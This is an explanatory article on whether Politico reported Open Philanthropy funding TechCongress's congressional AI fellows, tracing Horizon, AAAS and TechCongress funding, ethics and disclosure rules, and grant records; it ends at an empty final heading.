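# Did Politico report that Open Philanthropy funded TechCongress's AI fellows in Congress?

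## Fellowships that pay people to work in Congress

In late 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Politico did not report that Open Philanthropy funded the fellows of TechCongress, another nonprofit that places technologists on Capitol Hill. TechCongress appears in the coverage as a separate programme with its own funders.

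A fellow works for a fixed term in a host office, which may be a senator's office, a committee, a federal agency or a think tank, and is usually paid by an outside organisation. The practice is old and common. In Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) wrote of hundreds of outside-funded fellows across the government.

### Why Congress borrows staff

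Congress closed its own agency for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Bordelon that the closure was a major cause of today's shortage of technical knowledge in Congress and that tightening staff budgets had made the shortage worse. About a decade earlier, as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable".

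Staffing figures support his point, though mostly for the House. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a 2018 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites Brookings Institution figures for 1979 to 2015. House offices lost 3,040 staffers over that period. Senate staffing stayed roughly flat, falling by 35, while most states' populations grew.

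Host offices don't pay fellows' salaries, which is much of the appeal. But Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so lawmakers never build up lasting expertise. By Moore's count, two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay in Congress, and just under a third manage to. An office that cannot afford to keep its fellow is likely to want a new one.

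Few of the people involved defend outside fellowships as the best way to staff a legislature. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called them an essential way to recruit experts, but said in the same interview that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary. A House committee on modernising Congress reached a similar view. The Levin Center's *ModCom Recommendations* (2024) lists the committee's proposals, which include more capacity for policy staff and a restored Office of Technology Assessment.

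### Four organisations

Moore founded TechCongress in late 2015, after his trouble with the cybersecurity bill. It has placed fellows in congressional offices every year since 2016, nearly 100 of them by December 2023. Moore told Bordelon that it looks for people with a general interest in technology policy, and that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is a "red flag". The phrase "TechCongress's AI fellows" is therefore slightly inaccurate, although some of its fellows worked on AI bills in 2023.

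The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships in Congress and federal agencies for about fifty years. In 2023 it placed more than 270 scientists and engineers. That October it added a "rapid response cohort" of six AI specialists in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, had suggested the idea to the association's chief executive over dinner in July.

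Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It took its name in 2014, became a separate organisation in 2017, and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for many of them. It started the fellowship that Horizon now runs, but it does not place anyone in Congress itself.

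Horizon began in 2022. Politico's article of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, describes it as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created". The team that became Horizon first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up their own legal entity and took over paying salaries. Politico calls Zwetsloot a co-founder, while Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for prospective donors, points to an article that calls him the founder.

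Horizon and TechCongress overlap in where they place fellows. The House Science Committee had a Horizon AI fellow when Politico published in October 2023, and by December it also appeared on the list of offices with TechCongress fellows working on AI. A reader who knew only that the committee had "an AI fellow" could not tell which programme the fellow came from.

### How the arrangement works

A foundation, company or private person gives money to a nonprofit, which recruits, selects and pays the fellows. A host office agrees to take a fellow and directs the daily work. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), House members have the right to select or approve the people who come to work for them, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

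The donor may therefore never deal with the fellow and may have no say in who gets the job. The companies and grantmakers in Politico's coverage all insisted that they had none. When someone writes that X "funds" a fellow, X can be either the donor or the nonprofit that pays the fellow, and both uses are correct, though incomplete. Politico used the phrase "Open Philanthropy fellows" for people whom Horizon selected and paid.

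POGO found that AAAS has more than 30 partner organisations that choose and pay their own fellows, while AAAS helps the fellows find placements. Sometimes the sponsor is the fellow's employer, which keeps paying the scientist's salary during a year in a senator's office.

### The legal basis

Politico wrote in its October article that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits such as Horizon to pay fellows who work on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The statute supports the claim about the federal government much better than the claim about Capitol Hill.

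The Act's provisions, now in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, allow a "Federal agency" to take in an employee of an "other organization" for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. A nonprofit can qualify as an "other organization" if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. "Federal agency" includes executive agencies and military departments, so the Act can plausibly apply to Horizon's placements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

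For the legislative branch, the Act's definition lists the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Architect of the Capitol and a few others, including the now-defunct Office of Technology Assessment. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies", but on its face the Act is a poor fit for a fellow working in a senator's office.

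Each chamber has its own rule for that case. House Rule 24 bans "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money that tops up a member's official budget. The House adopted it in 1977, after a commission concluded that private corporations and other outsiders should not pay for the House's official business. An ethics committee soon extended the ban to donated services, because free labour also subsidises an office, but exempted fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no "undue advantage to special interest groups". A 1990 House Ethics Committee letter set guidelines for applying this exemption, and they still govern members' offices.

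The House definition of a fellow describes a mid-career professional who keeps drawing "the usual compensation" from a sponsoring employer. It fits a chemist on loan from a company better than someone a nonprofit hires to place in Congress. But the House Ethics Committee also accepts the second arrangement. In one of its manual's examples, a member may take on a visiting fellow who lives on a stipend from an educational programme in Washington.

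The equivalent ban in the Senate is Rule 38. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* states that fellowships do not break it if they exist primarily to educate the fellow and are not used to get the office's core work done. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets that test. The distinction must be hard to maintain in offices so short of experts, since the main reason to want an AI fellow in 2023 was to have someone who understood the AI bills.

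### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Both chambers restrict what a fellow may work on. A House fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except through what the fellow learns. The House Ethics Committee gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, pays her to spend a year with the Science Committee. She may do this if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The committee also acknowledges in its manual that House rules "technically" cannot be enforced against people who are not House employees. A Senate fellow paid by an outside entity may not work on issues related to that entity's interests.

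The chambers have differed most on disclosure. Senate Rule 41, as printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, expressly covers members' own offices as well as committees. Anyone who works full-time for more than 90 days without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside source pays someone for more than four weeks of work, the supervisor must report who pays and how much. The reports are due when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter, and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) directs offices to file them with the Senate's Office of Public Records, where anyone may read them. Fellows paid above a threshold, which was $150,160 a year in 2025, must also file a personal financial disclosure.

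The House had nothing comparable in 2023. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Tim Stretton had told the modernisation committee that the House kept no records on fellows, so nobody could say how many there were.

That has partly changed. The Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) describes a report in which the House Sergeant at Arms warned that not knowing who funds fellowships "could create a significant vulnerability". Since 3 January 2026, guidelines have required a host office to file a signed agreement before a fellow can get a House identity card or network account, and have limited fellowships to 12 months within five years. The committee describes the form as a certification that the office is complying with House rules, and doesn't mention a public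 register or a requirement to name the donor. The committee's *Committees Congressional Handbook* (June 2026) still only "strongly encourages" committees to put the terms of a fellow's service in writing.

The Senate's files on fellows are often incomplete. POGO reviewed 442 supervisors' reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent left out the source of the fellow's pay. It also checked the AAAS alumni directory against the Senate's files and found that only 30 percent of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both of the required forms. These figures predate the AI fellowships by five years, and POGO campaigns for tighter rules and had two congressional fellows of its own at the time, but anyone could repeat its count of the documents.

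Even a complete form need not name the donors who fund a fellowship. POGO cites the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies, whose fellows correctly listed the institute as their source of pay. Its fellowship sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute, but no rule required anyone to disclose this on the form. Similarly, a Senate report could show that Horizon, not TechCongress, was paying a particular fellow, but it would not show who had given Horizon the money. That information would have to come from grant records or the organisations themselves.

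### Effective altruism and the argument over which risks come first

The conflict rules are easiest to apply when the sponsor sells something. A drug company, for example, has an interest in drug prices. A grantmaker's interest may be a view about what Congress should worry about, and the Senate's published summary doesn't make clear whether the rules cover that. Critics of Open Philanthropy's role in 2023 thought they should.

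Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises catastrophic risks from AI. Politico calls these "long-term" risks, meaning harm from future systems, including human extinction, rather than from systems already in use. The idea had gained considerable support by that autumn. In May 2023, some leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a letter organised by the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI".

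Other researchers thought lawmakers should not start with existential danger. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in October that this focus would distract Congress from the ways AI was already spreading bias and misinformation and weakening copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked what evidence showed they were likely.

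Much of the dispute is about whether attention to one set of risks takes attention away from the other. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for the think tank RAND, said that analysts can and should discuss both at once. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress takes up a technology once and then moves on, so it may never address the risks it leaves for later. That is a fair point about how Congress tends to behave, but it was a prediction, and neither of Politico's two articles names a bill on bias or privacy that stalled because members were focused on extinction risks.

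The one specific proposal in dispute came from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who wanted to make companies obtain a licence for work on advanced AI. Raji expected licensing to entrench the few firms that could afford to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial or personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued instead that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

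## What Politico reported, and how the organisations replied

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* mentions TechCongress in one sentence, among the replies to critics. Politico reported that Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine both "pointed to other groups that fund congressional tech fellows, including TechCongress" and AAAS, presumably to make the point that outside money for congressional fellows was ordinary. "Fund" here means paying the fellows. Politico didn't report who gives money to TechCongress, and by including it among "other groups", the article distinguished it from the arrangement it was describing.

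### The October article

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of "more than a dozen AI fellows" through Horizon, a figure that includes fellows at federal agencies and think tanks as well as in Congress. It named six congressional hosts: the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, and the Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time, so four of the six had a current Horizon fellow working on AI.

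The four offices were important to AI legislation. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on the issue, and Blumenthal was one of the two senators behind the licensing proposal. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. In September 2023, senators met researchers and technology executives at an AI Insight Forum that was closed to journalists and the public. Photographs from inside show at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich.

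Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since then. He told Politico that the number was "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend for another year.

Much of the article concerns Open Philanthropy's links to two AI companies. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

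The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's spokespeople declined to comment on the record, and OpenAI's declined to comment.

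### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and that they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the things its fellows would do. If Open Philanthropy has a stake in AI policy, the fellowship it described did not meet Stretton's standard.

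Stretton also described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes further than the October evidence. The money came from a grantmaker whose financial and personal ties to two AI companies are a reason for concern, but the companies themselves did not pay.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected instead that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI firms. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation". He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

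Levine stressed that the two organisations were separate. He said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...", even while Horizon's founders were still working as its consultants. Zwetsloot said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He also denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, which Politico contrasted with an older Open Philanthropy document.

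Zwetsloot gave a fuller account seven weeks later, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first took about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talked to possible hosts, and Horizon funded a placement only if both the fellow and the host wanted it. The fellow and host decided together what work the fellow would do. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Horizon kept this well below private-sector pay to attract people who would later accept a government salary.

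Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy's launch grants gave Horizon "some runway" but that it now had to raise funds from many sources. The editors named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Horizon had a written policy of refusing money from donors who appeared to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship.

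If these accounts are accurate, Open Philanthropy was not picking people and sending them to chosen senators. The accounts are a weaker reply to Stretton, whose test depends on the funder's interests regardless of who selects the fellow. A grantmaker can also shape the supply of advisers by choosing which programme to fund. Horizon's policy on donors is relevant to that problem, but applying it requires judging a donor's motives. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a "specific" policy outcome.

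Levine also called it misguided to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". He said that the 2017 grant to OpenAI supported safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose net worth Politico put at nearly $19 billion, pledged that any returns from his Anthropic investment would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

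The pledge deals with personal enrichment, but some interest remains, since a more valuable Anthropic would mean more money for the causes Moskovitz supports. He also told Politico that his investment and his philanthropy had the same aim, the safety and security of "transformative AI". That may well be sincere, and it makes the financial charge less persuasive, but it also confirms that he had the kind of policy interest Stretton was worried about.

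Zwetsloot did not reply when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, and his published interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy doesn't give a share either. In the replies that Politico printed, neither he nor Levine explained what host offices had learned about the original donor. The connection was hardly secret, since Horizon published its fellows' biographies and Open Philanthropy had a web page about the fellowship. But this is a weak form of the disclosure Skaggs was asking for, because it relies on a senator's staff to look up a nonprofit's donors.

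### Licensing

Part of Deborah Raji's worry about licensing was that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for it. Politico's best evidence that some were doing so came from RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity.

On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email, said the document was not yet final, and denied that Open Philanthropy's money influenced RAND's recommendations.

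RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. In September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

People at a think tank with large Open Philanthropy grants were promoting licensing to Congress, but Politico did not show that any Horizon fellow was doing the same. The obvious candidate was the fellow in Blumenthal's office, but the senator's spokesperson would not say whether that fellow was working on the licensing plan.

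Levine and the critics disagreed about whom licensing would burden, but they had different competitors in mind. Levine meant the start-ups and independent researchers who would escape the rules "because they are building less dangerous systems". Suresh Venkatasubramanian was concerned about limits on who may do "risky" work at all, which he expected to put today's leaders in the "pole position". Both predictions could come true. A small company with a modest model might gain from rules that apply only to its largest rivals, but one trying to build a model as powerful as theirs would need the same licence and have less money to get it. Levine's reply addresses only the company with the modest model. Whom licensing would burden also depends heavily on compliance costs, which neither side estimated for Politico.

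### The December article and the AAAS cohort

Stretton's complaint about industry money fits the December story much better. Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AAAS's rapid response cohort in the Senate. According to AAAS, the five companies supplied about 35 percent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors provided the rest.

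Horizon was one of those nonprofits. Zwetsloot said it had given $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to "help AAAS launch its AI program". Politico did not report the cohort's total budget, so Horizon's share is unclear. Its December article described Horizon as the organisation through which Open Philanthropy "funds its own congressional AI fellowship".

Craig Mundie, who proposed the cohort, still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He also helped raise the money and contributed a "small amount" himself. "I sent the note to my friends, many of my friends run these companies," he told Bordelon, adding that what they did next was their choice. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that he had not acted for the company, and Microsoft declined to comment.

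AAAS had safeguards, and its chief program officer, Julia MacKenzie, said the companies could not influence which fellows were chosen or which offices they joined. But the arrangement was unusual for AAAS, whose main fellowship gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies gave to that programme in 2023, and Google and OpenAI had never given AAAS a grant before.

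Stretton compared the cohort to Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison is a good one whatever a donor believes, because companies were paying for the cohort to advise the people who might regulate them. Mundie's defence was that good policy requires talking to those "actually doing the stuff". That is a good reason for Congress to consult engineers, but it doesn't explain why their industry should pay for the staff who advise senators.

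Bordelon also found more visible sponsorship at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought this was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no part in choosing the fellows or their offices.

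### Moore's account of TechCongress

TechCongress comes across in the article as one of the more careful programmes. Bordelon reported that it contrasted its own "efforts to avoid conflicts of interest" with the laxer practice of some rival programmes. He did not describe it as receiving money from Open Philanthropy or Horizon.

TechCongress began with money from the technology industry. Its first funder was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Travis Moore told Bordelon that the organisation had since cut those ties. He said that for two years it had been an independent nonprofit that took no corporate money and relied on philanthropies "like the Knight and Ford Foundations".

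The Ford Foundation and Knight did support TechCongress. Ford's grant listing, *Techcongress Foundation*, shows $615,000 approved in November 2023, and TechCongress announced a $2.5 million investment from Knight.

Moore understood why ethics experts distrusted outside fellowships, but argued that fellows who know technology are "firmer checks on special interests". His own experience partly supports this, because he once had to ask a technology company to explain a bill to him. Graves also called TechCongress and AAAS a "really valuable kind of stopgap" while Congress would not pay for permanent experts.

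Moore ruled out only corporate money, and he introduced Knight and Ford with "like", as examples. Politico reported no comment from him on Open Philanthropy or Horizon. Horizon's tax filings list a $240,000 fellowship grant to the TechCongress Foundation, but neither article mentions the grant. It is consistent with Moore's statement, because Horizon is a nonprofit, but it means the two programmes were less separate than a reader of the December article would think.

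TechCongress has made one exception to its preference for generalists over people who want to work only on AI. In 2024 it advertised a 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, with a stipend of $190,000, for specialists to work in executive agencies. It described this as a one-time stopgap and its first programme outside Congress. Anyone who came across TechCongress through that announcement could easily have taken it for an AI organisation.

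### How the programmes could be confused

Politico reported that both Horizon and TechCongress had fellows at the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The table lists the congressional hosts Politico named for each programme in the two articles.

| Host office | Horizon (October) | TechCongress (December) | AAAS AI cohort (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee | Yes | Yes | |
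| Senate Commerce Committee | Yes, since hired by the committee | Yes | |
| Senator Heinrich | Yes | | Yes |
| Senator Rounds | Yes | | Yes |
| Senator Young | Yes, for biosecurity | | |
| Senator Blumenthal | Yes | | |
| Senator Thune | | Yes | |
| Senate Banking Committee | | | Yes |
| Senators Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly | | | Yes |

Someone who read both articles could easily have confused the two programmes. Politico's phrase "Open Philanthropy fellows" may have contributed, because it leaves out Horizon's name. A reader who remembered the donor but forgot the nonprofit might have assumed it was TechCongress, which had been placing people in Congress for much longer. This explanation is possible but not established.

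The programmes also drew applicants from some of the same circles. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the thread *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* includes a comparison of the Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS fellowships for applicants. It correctly describes them as separate programmes with different hosts and lengths of placement, but a quick reader might remember only that effective altruists were discussing all three. The association has continued, and TechCongress (2026) published a photograph of its own fellows and Horizon's together at a launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026.

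Politico could also have linked the two organisations in a correction, but stored copies of both articles carry no correction note. The copy of the late-December article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, is a reprint that Portside, a left-leaning news digest, emailed to readers six days after publication, so it would not show a later change. The article refers to Open Philanthropy money for "programs that place staffers in key congressional offices", in the plural, but names neither Horizon nor TechCongress.

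## What grant records show about Horizon and TechCongress

Most of Horizon's early funding came from Open Philanthropy. The published records of TechCongress's funding list no direct grant from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, but they show that Horizon gave TechCongress $240,000 in 2023, and some of that money may have originally come from Open Philanthropy.

### The 2022 cohort

The "nearly $3 million" in Politico's October article was $2,869,940, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Open Philanthropy recommended it in January 2022 for a cohort of fifteen, or about $191,000 per fellow. That average is not a salary, because some of the grants went to the fellows' host organisations and the total also covered other costs of running the programme. Placements also varied in length, since Open Philanthropy had advertised terms of 6 or 12 months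 with a possible second term.

The figure is easy to misread as a salary because it would be plausible pay for an expert in Washington. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists base pay in a later round of $190,000 or more for Horizon's senior fellows, but $130,000 for ordinary fellows and $78,000 for junior fellows. Four of the fifteen people in the 2022 cohort were junior fellows.

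Only two of the fifteen fellows went to Congress. According to biographies Open Philanthropy published, one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich on technology and energy and supported the Senate AI Caucus, and the other joined the Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science. Three went to federal agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Pentagon's policy office and the Department of Health and Human Services. The other ten went to think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment. Five of the fifteen specialised in biosecurity, but both congressional fellows worked on AI.

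If every placement had cost the same, the two in Congress would have accounted for about $383,000. The grant page gives no breakdown, so the actual figure could be well above or below that. Still, quoting $2.9 million as the cost of Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows in 2022 probably overstates it several times over.

Little of this money could have passed through Horizon in 2022, because Grantable, a grant-search site that draws on tax returns, lists Horizon's total spending that year as $222,005. Open Philanthropy was still making grants directly to fellows and hosts.

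### Horizon's income since its launch

Good Ventures then gave Horizon $11,837,990 for general support. Grantable's list of Horizon's funders dates the grant to 2023, but Horizon seems to have counted it as income in 2022, when its revenue was $11,937,990. That is exactly the grant plus $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The dates can differ because a charity may record a grant when a donor promises it, while a foundation reports it on payment. On these figures, Horizon's first year of income came entirely from funders linked to Open Philanthropy.

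Horizon received another $3.9 million in contributions in 2023 and spent $4.2 million. Remco Zwetsloot left open how much of the funding still came from Open Philanthropy, but the tax records allow a rough estimate. About three-quarters of all the contributions Horizon had reported by the end of 2023 came from Good Ventures and the Action Fund. The real share could be higher, because most of the 2023 contributions have no identified source and the other grants Grantable lists for that year total only $140,000.

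Grantable also lists $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. If that money were separate from the other listed grants, Horizon's grants for 2022 and 2023 would exceed its reported contributions by more than $2.6 million. The community foundation may have paid part of another donor's pledge, in which case the list counts some money twice, but the entry does not identify another donor.

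The sources of Horizon's funding are much less clear for 2024. Grantable lists no Good Ventures grant that year, although Horizon's revenue rose to $13.1 million. The two largest entries, $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, make up about 83 percent of revenue. Both organisations sponsor donor-advised funds.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives money to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends grants to other charities. Because the sponsor legally owns the money, it makes and reports the grants under its own name, and it doesn't have to disclose publicly who recommended them. So the $10.9 million could have come from Dustin Moskovitz, from another donor interested in AI risk, or from someone with no connection to either.

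Horizon's other named supporters in 2024 included Giving What We Can USA ($104,741), an effective altruist group that encourages people to donate, and the Packard Foundation ($75,000). These sums are small compared with the donor-advised money, so the records can't show how far Horizon's dependence on Open Philanthropy had fallen.

### The $240,000 grant to TechCongress

Cause IQ, a charity-data site, lists TechCongress as the recipient of a "Fellowship Grant" from Horizon. Horizon gave a larger grant with the same label, $543,982, to the Federation of American Scientists. The TechCongress grant must date from 2023, since it exceeds Horizon's total spending in 2022. It equaled about 7 percent of TechCongress's 2023 revenue. Horizon made only two grants in 2024, totaling $147,000, so it cannot have given TechCongress the same amount again that year.

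It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the $240,000 grant. Good Ventures had given Horizon general support, which Horizon could spend as it chose, including on grants to other nonprofits. Dividing Horizon's spending in proportion to the contributions it had received through the end of 2023 would attribute about $180,000 of the grant to Good Ventures and the Action Fund. But that is only a convention for dividing pooled money. Horizon might have paid for the grant out of a gift from someone else, in which case the correct figure would be zero.

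The label doesn't show which fellows the grant supported or what work they did. The records also don't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the grant or knew about it. Open Philanthropy's money may have helped pay a TechCongress fellow, but that is a much weaker claim than that Open Philanthropy funded TechCongress's fellows.

### TechCongress's other funders

Most of TechCongress's traceable funding came from large foundations with a general interest in technology and government. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, lists Reid Hoffman and NetGain, a Ford Foundation initiative, as seed funders. New America, a Washington think tank, housed TechCongress until 2021 and received the 2018 Ford Foundation grant, which also covered New America's own work.

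Knight Foundation's *Communities* page announces its May 2022 investment of $2.5 million in TechCongress. Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021) gives $2.25 million for the same grant and lists an earlier $1 million grant. A news report reprinted in TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* (2025) put Knight's total support at $3.9 million by 2022. Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* page records the first of its four grants for general operating costs. The Packard Foundation has made two grants for general support.

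| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation, to New America | April 2018 | $1,250,000, partly for TechCongress |
| Knight Foundation | October 2018 | $1,000,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2021 | $250,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | May 2022 | $200,000 |
| Knight Foundation | May 2022 | $2,500,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | July 2023 | $500,000 |
| Ford Foundation | November 2023 | $615,000 |
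| Packard Foundation | 2023 | $450,000 |
| Horizon | 2023 | $240,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | September 2024 | $250,000 |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $450,000 |

These grants fit what Travis Moore told Politico about relying on philanthropies, and TechCongress still states on its *Our Team* page that it takes no corporate contributions. The grants do not account for all its income. TechCongress's four grants dated 2023, from Ford, Hewlett, Packard and Horizon, total $1.8 million, about half of the $3.66 million in revenue ProPublica lists for that year. The comparison is rough because some of the grants run for several years.

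In the copy of TechCongress's own tax return that Siviq republishes, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces each large donor's name and the amount given. This is normal, because a public charity reports its large donors to the tax authorities but does not have to publish their names.

To show that it has broad public support, TechCongress must also report on its return how much its biggest private donors gave above a cut-off, which was about $188,000 per donor for 2021 to 2023. This total excludes gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities. It came to $4.63 million, nearly half of everything TechCongress raised in those three years. The published grants from Knight, Hewlett, Packard and Ford would account for about $3.8 million of it, if TechCongress recorded them in full during that period.

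That leaves roughly $870,000. It could be more money from the same four foundations. It could also include support from Democracy Fund, which lists TechCongress as a grantee without giving an amount, or a large gift from an unidentified donor. In principle that donor could be Good Ventures, but nothing in the return suggests this, and as a private foundation, Good Ventures would have to list the grant in its own public tax return.

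### Intermediaries and grant databases

Impala, another charity-data site, lists three of TechCongress's funders for 2024: Knight, the New Venture Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It lists the largest grant that year as over $1.3 million but does not attribute it to any of them. The list omits Hewlett's grant of September 2024. Cause IQ had recorded $500,000 from the community foundation and $200,000 from the New Venture Fund by the end of 2023.

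TechCongress's returns cannot confirm any of these entries because they do not show the donors' names. The two intermediaries' returns could, but they would not necessarily identify the original donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds and also makes grants of its own. The New Venture Fund runs projects with money from other foundations and donors. The community foundation has given to both Horizon and TechCongress, but this is weak evidence of a link between them because it handles the giving of many unrelated people.

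Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish databases of their grants, which would normally include any direct grant to TechCongress. Finding none would count against a direct grant but would not rule out funding by other routes. For example, Open Philanthropy lists the 2022 fellowship under the programme's name, as one sum that includes grants to several hosts, so a reader can't work out how much any particular host received. The database also doesn't show what grantees do with their money afterwards. Horizon's $240,000 grant is in Horizon's tax return because Horizon made it. A personal gift by Moskovitz or Tuna through a donor-advised fund could appear under the sponsor's name alone.

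### The AI Safety Fellowship

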